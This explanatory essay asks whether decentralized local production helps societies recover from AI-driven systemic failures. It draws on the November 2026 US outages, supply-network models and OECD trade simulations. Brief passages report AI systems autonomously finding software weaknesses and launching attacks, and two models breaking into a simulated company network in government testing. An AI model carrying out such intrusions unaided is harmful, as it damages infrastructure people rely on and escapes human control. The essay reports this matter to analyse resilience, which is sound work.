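# Can Decentralized Local Production Help Societies Recover from AI-Driven Systemic Failures?

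## What is an AI-driven systemic failure, and what counts as local production?

Decentralized local production means making food, power and everyday goods at many sites close to the people who use them, instead of at a few large sites far away. People have long recommended it as a safeguard against wars, disasters and broken supply chains. AI is a newer reason to recommend it, because power grids, banks and transport networks now depend on AI, and AI has also made it much easier to find security flaws in the software that runs them.

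A systemic failure spreads across organisations or sectors because they depend on one another or on the same thing. It is AI-driven if AI causes it or makes it worse. No society has yet had to recover from a large AI-driven failure, so most of the evidence on local production comes from earlier crises such as supply shocks, sieges and economic breakdowns, some of which are better comparisons than others. The closest thing to direct evidence is small in scale and came from the United States in November 2026.

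### The outages of November 2026

Chiacu, Alper and Stone reported technology failures on every weekday from Thursday, November 12 to Tuesday, November 17 (*As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). The table below follows the chronology in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and adds the first failure from Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026).

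| Date | What stopped or slowed | The operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 12–13 | Microsoft 365: email above all, with trouble in Teams and other services | A hidden Windows defect that surfaced under load |
| Nov 13 | All US flights | Data flooded an old network during a cable replacement |
| Nov 16 | JPMorgan Chase, with online delays at several other large banks | A "software bug" |
| Nov 16 | Some United Airlines departures | A "technology issue" |
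| Nov 17 | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
| Nov 17 | Sign-in to Marriott's hotel website and app | A technical issue unrelated to security |
| Nov 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Most of this was over quickly. Email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and no messages were lost. The halt to air travel, only the second nationwide one since September 11, 2001, lasted a little more than four hours. But *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop* (Revell, 2026) reports that thousands of flights were cancelled.

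The explanations for the two biggest failures do not involve AI. At Microsoft, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but this time it exposed a defect in how those servers ran Windows, and they stopped responding. The flight disruption happened while workers were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) site in Arkansas. The work flooded the network with more data than an older system could handle. ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that four days later the agency had stopped installing one make of router but had not determined the root cause.

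Another account of the problems at the banks and the NSA makes AI an indirect cause. AI models now find security flaws in old software faster than technicians can repair them. Attackers have similar tools, so every known flaw is urgent. Staff install fixes in bulk without time to test for side effects, and some of the fixes break things. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked both the NSA slowdown and the bank outages to botched fixes of this sort. The scale of the repair work makes this account plausible. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that a single AI model had exposed.

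In mid-November, the evidence that AI-related patching had caused the outages was thin. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), a fact-check, noted that the press account of what banks and the NSA had told Congress rested on three anonymous sources and that the official explanations contradicted it. The second point seems too strong. A rushed patch can introduce a software bug, and installing patches is a large part of routine maintenance, so JPMorgan Chase and the NSA could both have been truthfully describing the same thing as the anonymous sources. Then, on November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that real-time AI security patching was to blame for the recent bank glitches, as *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported. Moynihan has an obvious interest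 in attributing the glitches to diligence, but he runs one of the banks that went down, and his statement is the best single piece of evidence there is.

Officials denied that anyone had attacked the country. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) ruled out, on the evidence so far, a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity and any malign actor. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said much the same at a congressional hearing on November 18 (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was involved, though he had earlier said on television that AI might be responsible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further, saying he saw no evidence, and no reason to believe, that the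 incidents were linked (Ibbetson, 2026, *Inside the secret briefings*).

These denials are largely compatible with the patching account. Clayton told Congress that the rate of patching and upgrading was rising and that people should expect some trouble from it. Warner, from the other party, also saw no sign of an attack, but he called his view preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that he had established no common cause. Only Rubio's statement really conflicts with the patching account, and even that conflict is limited, because a shared pressure to hurry links the outages only weakly. The bank outages were probably AI-driven in this indirect way, and the NSA slowdown may well have been. No public evidence supports saying the same of the flights or the email.

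Some of the week's outages were systemic individually. Trouble at one bank delayed customers at others, and trouble at one site in Arkansas grounded flights. The outages probably weren't systemic as a group, because nobody has found a common-cause failure behind the whole week. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many sites at once, such as a flaw in software they all run. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes the columnist John Herrman, who called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence", which seems about right.

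Local production had little to offer that week because the failures hit messages, payments and departures. A country full of small workshops and market gardens would still have had grounded planes and frozen bank apps. Mathis reports a burst of panic buying, but that was a problem of fear and stock levels, which new local producers would not have solved.

### Four kinds of failure, and what each leaves standing

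What local producers can do after a failure depends on what still works, which differs greatly between an attack, a malfunction, the loss of an AI service and an economic slump.

An attack is the kind of failure most people picture, and it can do the most physical harm. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that hackers in several European countries have broken into internet-connected supermarket refrigerators and spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. It does not attribute those break-ins to AI, but it also reports that Google had, for the first time, identified attackers whose AI systems found weaknesses and launched attacks with no human involved. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, based on four roundtables, describes attackers already using AI to target industrial controllers, the small computers that open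 valves and run motors. AI's ability to carry out attacks is also growing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided.

An attacker who gains access to a controller can ruin whatever it moves or keeps cold. Land, buildings, skills and any machines that were never on the network survive. Local producers can contribute more after this kind of failure than after any other, provided their equipment does not share the weakness. A corner shop with the same connected refrigerator as the supermarket loses its food on the same night. Recovery is also harder than after an accident because the attacker may be waiting to strike again once repairs are made.

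When a malfunction or a hurried change causes the failure, nobody is trying to prolong the damage, and the operator often knows what changed just before the service stopped. The November outages were of this kind. People lose the service, usually for hours or days, but the machines, the stocks and most of the data remain intact. Household supplies and some cash will normally meet people's needs until the service returns, which is likely to happen before a local producer could make any difference.

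That holds until the malfunction reaches something physical. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts the failure of an AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off power and water. AI may also do worst when a crisis is spreading. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems in infrastructure handle the kinds of uncertainty their training data can represent but struggle with cascading failures that go beyond it. It recommends limiting how far such systems may act alone.

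A society can lose an AI service while everything physical still works. A data centre fails, or a company or government deliberately switches off a model that has turned out to be dangerous, and every organisation that relied on the model has to manage without it. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. AI in turn needs data centres, the electricity and water to run them, and telecommunications. If a grid operator needs an AI service to balance the grid, and the AI service needs power from that grid, a failure of either can bring down both, and neither can easily restart first. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of AI's own infrastructure for this reason, so that one failed component does not bring down the rest.

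Here, people who can still do the job by hand are scarce. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers gradually and so leave fewer chances for anyone to step in. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives an example from before the current wave of AI. Many US government systems run on COBOL, a programming language so old that introductory courses rarely teach it. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the computers worked and the money was available, but states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits flowing. A local producer is useful in this kind of failure if its work never depended on the missing service, or if its staff remember how to do without it. Being small or nearby does not guarantee either.

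In an economic disruption, even the AI keeps running. Suppose AI quickly takes over a large share of paid work. People without wages buy less, firms lose sales and cut more jobs, borrowers default, and banks stop lending even to sound businesses. Fields, factories, power lines and skills are all intact, but the income and credit needed to put them to use are gone. The evidence that AI will do this still consists mostly of warnings. A group of attorneys general told Congress in September 2026 that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Price calls claims of imminent mass unemployment premature, but he argues that nobody can predict when such disruptions will happen and that governments should prepare for being wrong.

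This case is hard for local producers because the town can still make things but lacks customers with money. A small firm with one bank and no reserves may close before a large one does. Local production could still help if people grow food for themselves or trade without cash, but that is different from running a business.

In practice the four kinds overlap. In November, fear of attack led to hurried patches, which caused malfunctions. How long a failure lasts may matter as much as its kind. Stocks can cover a few days, so production becomes decisive only when a failure outlasts what people have stored. The most extreme case, far beyond the November outages, is global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a continental or global loss of electricity and industry lasting months or years.

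### Decentralized, local and self-sufficient

Local production, decentralized production and self-sufficiency are different things, though people who argue about local production often use the terms interchangeably. Local production means making a good near the people who use it, wherever the inputs come from. A town bakery that uses imported flour and grid power therefore counts as local production. Decentralized production means making the same good at many separate sites instead of a few, as when a region has forty such bakeries rather than one bread factory. Self-sufficiency means meeting a town's needs with local labour, inputs, tools and energy. The town with this bakery is still far from self-sufficient, because the bakery's flour and electricity come from outside, and its oven almost certainly does too.

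Decentralized production is also not always local. A drug company with ten plants on four continents has decentralized its production, but most of its patients don't live near a plant. Production can be local without being decentralized, as when a town gets its bread from a single giant factory next door.

The failures above would affect the bakery in very different ways. If card payments stop, it can sell for cash. If an attack takes down the grid, the oven goes cold even if there is plenty of flour. If the shipping company loses the AI service that plans its routes, the bakery can keep baking until its flour runs out. In a slump, the bakery can still make bread, but its customers cannot pay for it. Local production clearly helps only in the first case, and even then the bakery needs customers who keep cash at home.

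Resilience is the ability to limit the first loss, restore essential functions and adapt afterwards. Bakeries can do well at one of these and badly at another. If a fire or a broken oven closes one of forty bakeries, the first loss is limited because the other thirty-nine keep baking. Restoring bread production after a long power cut depends on having generators, fuel and somebody who can fix an oven. Adapting might mean switching to whatever grain grows nearby, and a skilled baker may manage that better than a factory line built around one kind of dough. So a claim that local production "adds resilience" is incomplete without details of which ability it improves and against which kind of failure.

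Then there is the price. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a producer reaches roughly its lowest cost per unit. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a bakery pays $600 a day for rent, oven and staff however much it bakes, and another $1 in ingredients and energy for each loaf. The cost per loaf is then

cost = 1 + 600 / (loaves per day)

A loaf costs $3.00 at 300 loaves a day, $1.20 at 3,000, and $1.10 at 6,000, and the cost can never fall below $1.00. If "roughly the lowest cost" means within 10% of that floor, the minimum efficient scale is 6,000 loaves a day. A town that eats 3,000 loaves a day pays ten cents more per loaf than it would if its bakery were twice the size. A village that eats 300 pays nearly three times what it would pay the big bakery, before delivery costs. The extra cost is like an insurance premium that people pay every day, whether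 or not anything fails. Many towns would accept it for bread. But a computer chip plant must sell to much of the world to cover its fixed costs, so the premium for a town-sized producer would be far too high to accept.

People who expect gains from local production tend to worry about depending on a few distant suppliers or on systems that somebody else controls. They include advocates of local food, small-scale manufacturing and neighbourhood power networks, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who favours decentralized defences against powerful technologies. Doubters worry about cost and about a flood or power cut hitting all of one's suppliers at once because they are in the same place. Among them is the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, which doubts that relocalisation, meaning policy that shifts purchases from foreign to domestic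 suppliers, makes economies steadier. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how long a failure would last and whether small producers would share the fault that stopped the large ones. They also disagree about which remedy should come first, and several other proposals could all cost less than duplicating production locally. After the November outages, Mullin wanted companies to warn customers before big upgrades, and VandeHei and Allen told readers to keep cash and emergency supplies. Price wants a reserve of trained workers, and Pendleton and colleagues want AI in infrastructure to meet established standards of resilience.

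## When are many small producers safer than a few large ones?

Suppose ten towns get all their bread from one large plant, which fails in 5% of years. Assume that a failure wipes out the whole year's output, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic short. The alternative is ten local plants, one per town, each a tenth of the size. A small plant probably has fewer technicians and less backup equipment, so assume each one fails in 10% of years. Assume also that the plants fail independently, so a fire in one town doesn't make a breakdown in the next more likely.

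With one plant, the chance of losing more than half of the region's bread is 5% a year. With ten, at least six must fail in the same year. The chance that exactly k of them do is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k plants out of ten. For six plants this comes to 210 × 0.000001 × 0.6561, or 0.0138%. Seven failures add 0.0009%, and eight or more add almost nothing. The total is about 0.015%, or once in roughly 6,800 years.

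The average loss, however, is higher with small plants. The large plant loses everything in 5% of years, so its average loss is 5%. Each small plant makes a tenth of the output and loses it in 10% of years, so the ten together lose an average of 10 × 10% × 10% = 10%. At least one of them is down in 65% of years (1 − 0.9^10). The region loses twice as much bread in the long run, but a disaster becomes almost impossible. A similar pattern holds for stocks of goods. *Centralization versus decentralization* (Schmitt, Sun and colleagues, 2015) found that when supply may be disrupted but demand is steady, spreading stock over several sites makes costs less variable. If only demand is uncertain, one central stock is better.

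The 0.015% figure is for the region as a whole. A single town benefits from it only if towns with working plants send bread to towns whose plants have failed, which takes trucks, passable roads and a willingness to ship food away in a bad year. Without that trade, local production could leave each town worse off, because a town that eats only what its own plant bakes has no bread in 10% of years, compared with 5% under the old arrangement.

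### A fault that all ten plants share

Now let the ten plants run the same control software, and let a flaw in it stop all of them in 3% of years. This is a common-cause failure, like the Windows defect behind the Microsoft outage. Call the chance of the shared fault c, the chance that a plant fails by itself p, and the chance that separate failures alone take out more than half of output q. Then

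chance of a large loss = c + (1 − c) × q = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.00015 ≈ 3.0%

average loss = c + (1 − c) × p = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 12.7%

The chance of a large loss is now about 200 times what it was. Building more plants would not help, because even a hundred plants would shrink q to practically zero but leave c at 3%. If the shared fault struck in 5% of years, the ten plants would be no better than the single one at avoiding disasters, and their average loss would be much higher.

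Using different software makes a large loss less likely, but with only two systems the reduction is small. Suppose five plants run one system and five run another, and each system has an independent 3% chance of a flaw that stops all its plants. If one flaw strikes, a single ordinary breakdown among the other five plants pushes the loss past half. The chance of a large loss therefore falls only to about 2.5%, although losing everything becomes very rare. With five systems, each running two plants, the chance of a large loss falls to about 0.2%.

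Plants that are close together can also fail from a common cause. Having several plants protects supply if one catches fire, but much less if a hurricane hits them all. When Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, Baxter, the largest supplier of saline bags to US hospitals, had three major plants on the island. One ran on backup generators for weeks, the others had intermittent power, and hospitals across the mainland rationed saline (Papachristou, Rahimian and Azadegan, *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains*, 2023).

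The common cause may also be hidden. A manufacturer with two suppliers can discover that both buy from the same firm further up the chain. *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multitier Supply Networks* finds that the manufacturer always wants less of this overlap, but its direct suppliers may prefer more and choose their sources accordingly. Papachristou and colleagues simulated correlated supplier failures in three small real supply chains, giving every product ten suppliers. They measured resilience as the highest supplier failure rate at which most products could still be made. Resilience fell steadily as the failures became more correlated, and near perfect correlation the spare suppliers were useless because they all failed together.

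### Inputs, and why complex goods are fragile

So far we have assumed that the bakeries need no inputs. A real one needs inputs such as flour, yeast, water, electricity and packaging. If a bakery needs all five to run, and each is available 95% of the time independently of the others, it runs only 0.95^5 = 77% of the time.

The next table applies the same odds to whole years and shows the versions of the example together. The rows that include inputs leave out the software fault.

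| Arrangement | Chance of losing more than half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | 5% | 5% |
| Ten small plants, independent | 0.015% | 10% |
| Ten small plants with the shared software fault | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| One large plant that needs five inputs | 26% | 26% |
| Ten small plants, each with five suppliers of its own | 5% | 30% |
| Ten small plants, all with the same five suppliers | 23% | 30% |

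If all ten plants buy from the same five suppliers, they are barely safer than the large plant. Fifty separate suppliers would make them much safer, but a small region would struggle to support that many. An easier remedy may be to add a second independent source for each input. Each input would then be available 99.75% of the time, and all five at once almost 99% of the time. This helps a large plant as much as a small one.

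The multiplication behind the 77% is also the core of a well-known model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the part whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Production in his model consists of n tasks, and expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B

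Here k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everything goes right. Each q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after one worker does one task. Because the q's are multiplied together, a firm cannot make up for bad work on one task with more workers or with excellent work on another. If q halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%.

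Small drops in quality do more damage when a product requires more tasks. At 99% quality per task, a product with five tasks keeps 95% of its value, and a product with a hundred tasks keeps 37%. At 99.9% quality, the hundred-task product keeps 90%. A slightly less skilled workforce therefore hurts a maker of aircraft engines much more than a bakery. Kremer also shows that firms with good workers gain most from hiring more good workers, so skilled people end up working together, often in large cities where they can find one another. Spreading complex production over many towns would break up those teams.

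A firm that makes its own inputs no longer depends on a bad supplier, but Kremer notes that it becomes exposed to a breakdown anywhere along its own, longer production chain. McDonald's in Russia, for example, arranged its own beef production because it could neither buy good enough beef locally nor import it. Kremer adds that trade restrictions can paralyse production because they stop firms from importing inputs to get around a domestic bottleneck. Both points count against self-sufficiency more than against local production.

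Kremer's model is probably too bleak as a picture of a whole economy. He designed it to explain income gaps between countries, and its basic form assumes that every task is essential, mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. Real factories inspect parts, rework bad ones and keep spares. Data from real supply chains also suggest a milder effect. Across 34 of them, Papachristou and colleagues found that networks with more raw materials were less resilient, as their theory predicts, but they estimate that doubling the number of raw materials lowers resilience by only about 2%.

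### How a supply network can fail all at once

Suppliers have suppliers of their own. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models a large economy in which every firm needs m essential inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each supply link works with probability x, and could fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstood order. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce.

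Let r be the share of suppliers able to produce. A given supplier comes through with probability xr, all n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n, and so the firm can produce with probability

R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

The firms at the start of the chain buy ordinary goods off the shelf and can always produce, so r begins at 1. Applying the formula once per layer gives the share of firms still working at each later layer. The table shows the results for firms with two inputs and two possible suppliers of each.

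| Chance that a link works | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | In an endlessly deep chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 90% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 82% | 42% | 0% |

In the last column, the share of working firms declines gradually to about 79% as links become less reliable, then falls straight to zero when x drops below 27/32 (about 84.4%). Elliott and colleagues call this a precipice. An economy near the edge can survive any number of separate accidents, but it collapses if every link weakens slightly at once. They suggest that tighter credit, a backlog in the commercial courts or an epidemic could cause such a weakening. A slump in which banks stop lending would be a much bigger shock of the same type.

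The other two columns are a reason not to take the zero literally, because the drop is sudden only in very deep chains. With ten layers it becomes a steep slope, and with three it is hardly noticeable. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for local production, because a baker who buys from a nearby miller who buys from a nearby farmer has a short chain. But only the grain has a short chain, while the miller's spare parts and the farmer's diesel come through long ones. Elliott and colleagues show that when one product reaches the point of sudden collapse, everything that uses it, directly or indirectly, can fail with it.

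The drop also disappears if firms can buy from any working supplier, as in an ideal open market, or if each firm needs only one special input. So a plant that uses standard, interchangeable parts may be safer than one that depends on a particular nearby workshop.

Independent owners won't necessarily keep a supply network away from the point where a small shock can make production collapse. Each firm pays for its own precautions, such as visits to suppliers and backup contracts, while some of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. When suppliers seem dependable, a firm can save money by doing less, and splitting production among many small owners does not remove that incentive. Elliott and colleagues prove that, over a range of conditions, these choices leave the network exactly at the point of collapse, where a planner acting for everyone would never put it.

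It is uncertain how much of this happens in reality. Failures certainly spread. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut about 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, though this was far from the collapse of an entire network. The paper's closest real example is the former Soviet Union, where the institutions that support contracts weakened across the economy during the transition to markets.

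### Measuring collapse against producing alone

A damaged trading economy might still produce more than a healthy one whose producers don't trade. *How connected is too connected?* (Vié and Morales, 2019) uses this comparison to define collapse. In its model, a network of 100 producers collapses when its total output falls below what the same producers would make, on average, with no links.

An isolated producer makes 1 unit. A producer with n partners makes 2n units, but makes nothing if any partner fails. If each producer fails with probability p, expected output is 1 − p for the isolated producer and 2n(1 − p)^n for the connected one. At p = 10%, the isolated producer averages 0.9 units and one with five partners averages 5.9. A connected producer averages more than an isolated one until it has about 44 partners. At p = 50%, the isolated producer averages 0.5 units and the one with five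 partners only 0.31. In simulations, Vié and Morales found that the risk of collapse stays low and then rises steeply as individual failures become more common. The rise starts at a lower failure rate when producers have more links, or when a few hubs hold most of them.

The comparison is a good idea, but several assumptions bias the result. Every partner is essential and none is a backup, so a new partner can never make a producer safer. The model also assumes that isolated producers fail no more often than connected ones, though by Kremer's reasoning a producer who makes everything alone has more ways to fail. Finally, the threshold is an average, which even isolated producers often miss. At p = 10%, a hundred of them would fall below it in about 42% of runs, usually by a trivial amount, and the model would count each of those runs as a collapse. The comparison still supports the fairly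 modest conclusion that cutting ties helps only when failures are very common or each producer depends on a great many others. Otherwise, even a badly damaged network is worth keeping.

### Firebreaks between regions

A modular network is a middle course between full connection and isolation. It consists of dense clusters with only a few links between them, such as ten towns that each have their own mill and bakery and trade a little with the others. A failure that starts in one cluster has few ways to spread, but having so few links also makes it harder for help to get in, as it did for the town that ate only its own bread.

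Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, measured this trade-off with a model of falling sand. Grains, which represent load on a power grid, drop at random onto the points of two networks. A point that holds more than its capacity topples and passes its sand to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. When the researchers took two almost isolated networks and added links until about 7.5% of points had a connection to the other network, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess. Adding links beyond an optimum raised the chance again, because the extra links let in cascades from the other network and added load to the whole system.

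The best number of links between networks depends on the size of the failures people most want to prevent. In the model, isolation is best for preventing small cascades, but some connection is best for preventing large ones. Links that protect one network can also allow larger cascades across both, so the best number for one region may not be the best for the country. The review *Network resilience* (2020) also reports that links between clusters are essential and that more modularity may make a system less robust to cascades. *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks* (2020) finds that a very strong connection between two clusters, like a weak one, can stop a failure from spreading between them, as the thick central vein of a leaf does for its two halves.

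The biggest difference between the sandpile model and a real network is that load in the model crosses every link automatically, whereas people can close a road, refuse a shipment or disconnect a power line. Regions that trade in normal times and can separate in an emergency would get much of the benefit of both connection and isolation, provided they can separate without relying on the software that has just failed.

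### What the ten plants need in order to win

The ten plants lose more bread on average in every version of the example, so the case for them depends on one large loss being much worse than several small ones. This is surely true for food, since 10% less bread is a nuisance and no bread may mean hunger. If harm grows with the square of the loss, average harm is 0.050 for the single plant, 0.019 for ten independent plants, and 0.048 for ten plants with the shared software fault. That fault occurs in only 3% of years but removes nearly all of the ten plants' advantage. People can usually wait for furniture, so the average loss matters more there and the large plant is the better choice.

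The speed of repair, which most of these models ignore, could also change the result. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, gives recovery the same weight as withstanding the shock. If a small plant is back at work after six months, its average loss halves to 5%, the same as the large plant's. Such a quick repair is plausible when one plant breaks down and technicians from nine other towns can help, but much less so when all ten plants stop on the same day and compete for the same spare parts. Weisbuch and Battiston (2018), in *Production networks and failure avalanches*, found that bankruptcies stayed isolated when new firms quickly replaced bankrupt ones, but cascaded through the network in both directions when replacement took five times as long.

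Decentralization is most likely to help when a good has few essential inputs, each available from more than one source, when its plants differ in software, location and suppliers, and when the towns can ship to one another. Bread could meet these conditions. A medicine with dozens of specialised ingredients probably couldn't, but its supply may not need ten plants to become safer. Suppose two large plants each make half the supply and fail independently in 5% of years. More than half of output is lost only when both fail, which happens in 0.25% of years. The average loss is still 5%, as it would be with one plant. If harm is measured by the square of the loss, going from one plant to two brings just over half the improvement of going from one to ten with the same failure rate.

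## Do economies that buy at home ride out supply shocks better?

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami devastated the northeast coast of Japan and crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which alone would have taken about 0.1 points off national growth (0.046 × 2.2), but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

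Supply chains seem to explain much of the gap. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit-reporting agency that list the suppliers and customers of roughly half the firms in Japan. They identified more than 20,000 firms in the disaster area and compared sales at firms directly or indirectly linked to them with sales at firms further away in the network. Over the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and by 3.1 points at firms with a customer there. It also fell by 2.8 points at firms whose suppliers bought from the disaster area and by 2.1 points at firms whose customers sold to it.

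Carvalho and colleagues then modeled the whole economy and estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without any trade between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the estimated loss was 0.21 points, so these links more than doubled the damage. However, Japan would presumably have been poorer in every other year without them. All the links in the data were between Japanese firms, and buying at home did not protect these firms because the earthquake struck Japan itself. Buying abroad did not guarantee protection either, since American affiliates of Japanese multinationals also lost a lot of output in the following months.

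### Replaceable and irreplaceable suppliers

The many smaller disasters in the United States make it easier to see what kind of supplier matters. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 hurricanes, blizzards, floods and other disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for over 10% of their sales, so the researchers could tell which firms had a supplier in a disaster county. They left out supplier-customer pairs less than 300 miles apart to avoid counting storms that hit both firms.

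A disaster at one supplier cut the customer's sales growth by two to three percentage points, and the effect peaked about a year later. This is surprisingly large, since these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so the customers apparently never made up the lost sales. For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

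The effect differed greatly by type of input. The customer's growth fell by 5.0 points when the supplier made a differentiated product, meaning one not traded on a commodity exchange, but by only 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the product was more standard. Barrot and Sauvagnat found a gap in the same direction when they classified suppliers by research spending or by patents, though it was narrower, at about four points against two.

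When a disaster stopped one hard-to-replace supplier, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster hadn't hit them. A car plant that lacks one essential part has no use for seats either, so a local workshop that sells it seats can lose income because of a storm a thousand miles away.

So standard inputs seem to make a firm safer, which is consistent with the supply-network models. The US study provides little evidence on whether having suppliers nearby also helps, because its average supplier was more than 1,250 miles from the customer.

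### What happens in a model when every country turns inward

Relocalisation would change the mix of suppliers for a whole economy at once, and no natural disaster can test that. The usual evidence is a simulation that the OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions* (2025) reports. It compares today's trading world with a "localised" one in which every country does the following:

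- charges a 25% tariff on all imported goods, roughly the level in rich countries just after the Second World War
- pays subsidies worth 1% of GDP to domestic producers outside the service sector
- has firms that find it harder to switch between suppliers, which the model represents by halving the numbers that govern how readily buyers and sellers respond to a change in relative prices

In the localised world, global trade falls by more than 18% and global GDP by more than 5%. The modellers then apply the same shocks to both worlds, raising or lowering the cost of trading with one country or region at a time. In more than half of the economies, GDP is less stable in the localised world.

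These totals are almost identical to those in an earlier brief from the pandemic, the OECD's *Global value chains*, and probably come from the same model run. If so, they owe nothing to the trade shocks of 2025 and 2026. The brief gives more detail. Its test is a 10% change in a region's trading costs, and it measures instability by how far GDP moves, on average, from its starting level. The average movement is 0.63% in the trading world and 1.03% in the localised one. GDP becomes less stable in 16 of the 22 economies. Some of the results are:

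| Economy | Change in GDP from localising | Swings in GDP after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| India | −1.1% | Larger |
| China | −2.6% | Larger |
| Germany | −5.1% | Larger |
| France | −5.1% | Smaller |
| United States | −6.9% | Smaller |
| South Korea | −7.4% | Smaller |
| United Kingdom | −12.2% | Larger |
| Canada | −13.1% | Larger |

South Korea gains the most stability from localisation, but the trade-off is still poor. It permanently gives up 7.4% of its GDP to reduce its swings by three-quarters of a percentage point. If countries trade freely, a typical shock lowers world GDP from 100 to about 99.4. In a localised world, GDP is only 94.5 even in a year without a shock. Over two decades, the output lost to localisation adds up to more than a full year's GDP.

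The modellers explained on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, why an economy that trades less would suffer more from a trade shock. Localised countries still import materials and parts but have fewer places to get them, so domestic prices and production have to adjust more when something goes wrong. They gave the example of face masks. A mask is simple, but making one takes polypropylene fabric and specialised ultrasonic welding machines, so a country that wanted the whole supply chain at home would have to pay for a lot of equipment that stands idle between pandemics.

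The explanation is reasonable, but part of the result comes from an assumption. The model halves the ease of switching suppliers, which makes any economy less stable, whether or not it buys at home. The OECD defends this assumption by arguing that governments might make subsidies conditional on domestic purchasing. But governments could also subsidise plants that use standard parts, which would make switching easier. The brief gives no figure for stability without the assumption, so the finding that relocalisation is expensive is much better supported than the finding that it makes economies less stable.

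The cost is also for a very broad policy. The simulation has every country impose a 25% tariff at the same time, on toys and furniture as well as medicines. A government that wanted domestic production of only a few essentials would pay far less than 5% of GDP, though it would also get far less protection against supply shocks.

### Trade as a way to spread risk

Other OECD modelling also gives reason to doubt that buying at home is safer. It simulated production failures in one industry at a time and traced their effects through the world economy. Failures in a country's own industries generally harmed its other industries more than failures abroad did, partly because most industries still buy and sell mainly at home and partly because the world market offers more replacements. Most foreign failures had effects about a hundredth the size of the original failure, but a small share had effects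 more than three times its size.

In *Diversification through Trade* (2020), Francesco Caselli and colleagues argue that trade can make a country's income steadier by spreading its purchases and sales over many places. Economists have often assumed the opposite, because trade leads a country to specialise, and a specialised country suffers badly when its main industry does. The benefit of spreading can outweigh the risk of specialising when the main danger is something that hits the whole country at once, such as a recession or a bad government. Ten bakeries were better than one for the same reason, except that here the separate sites are countries.

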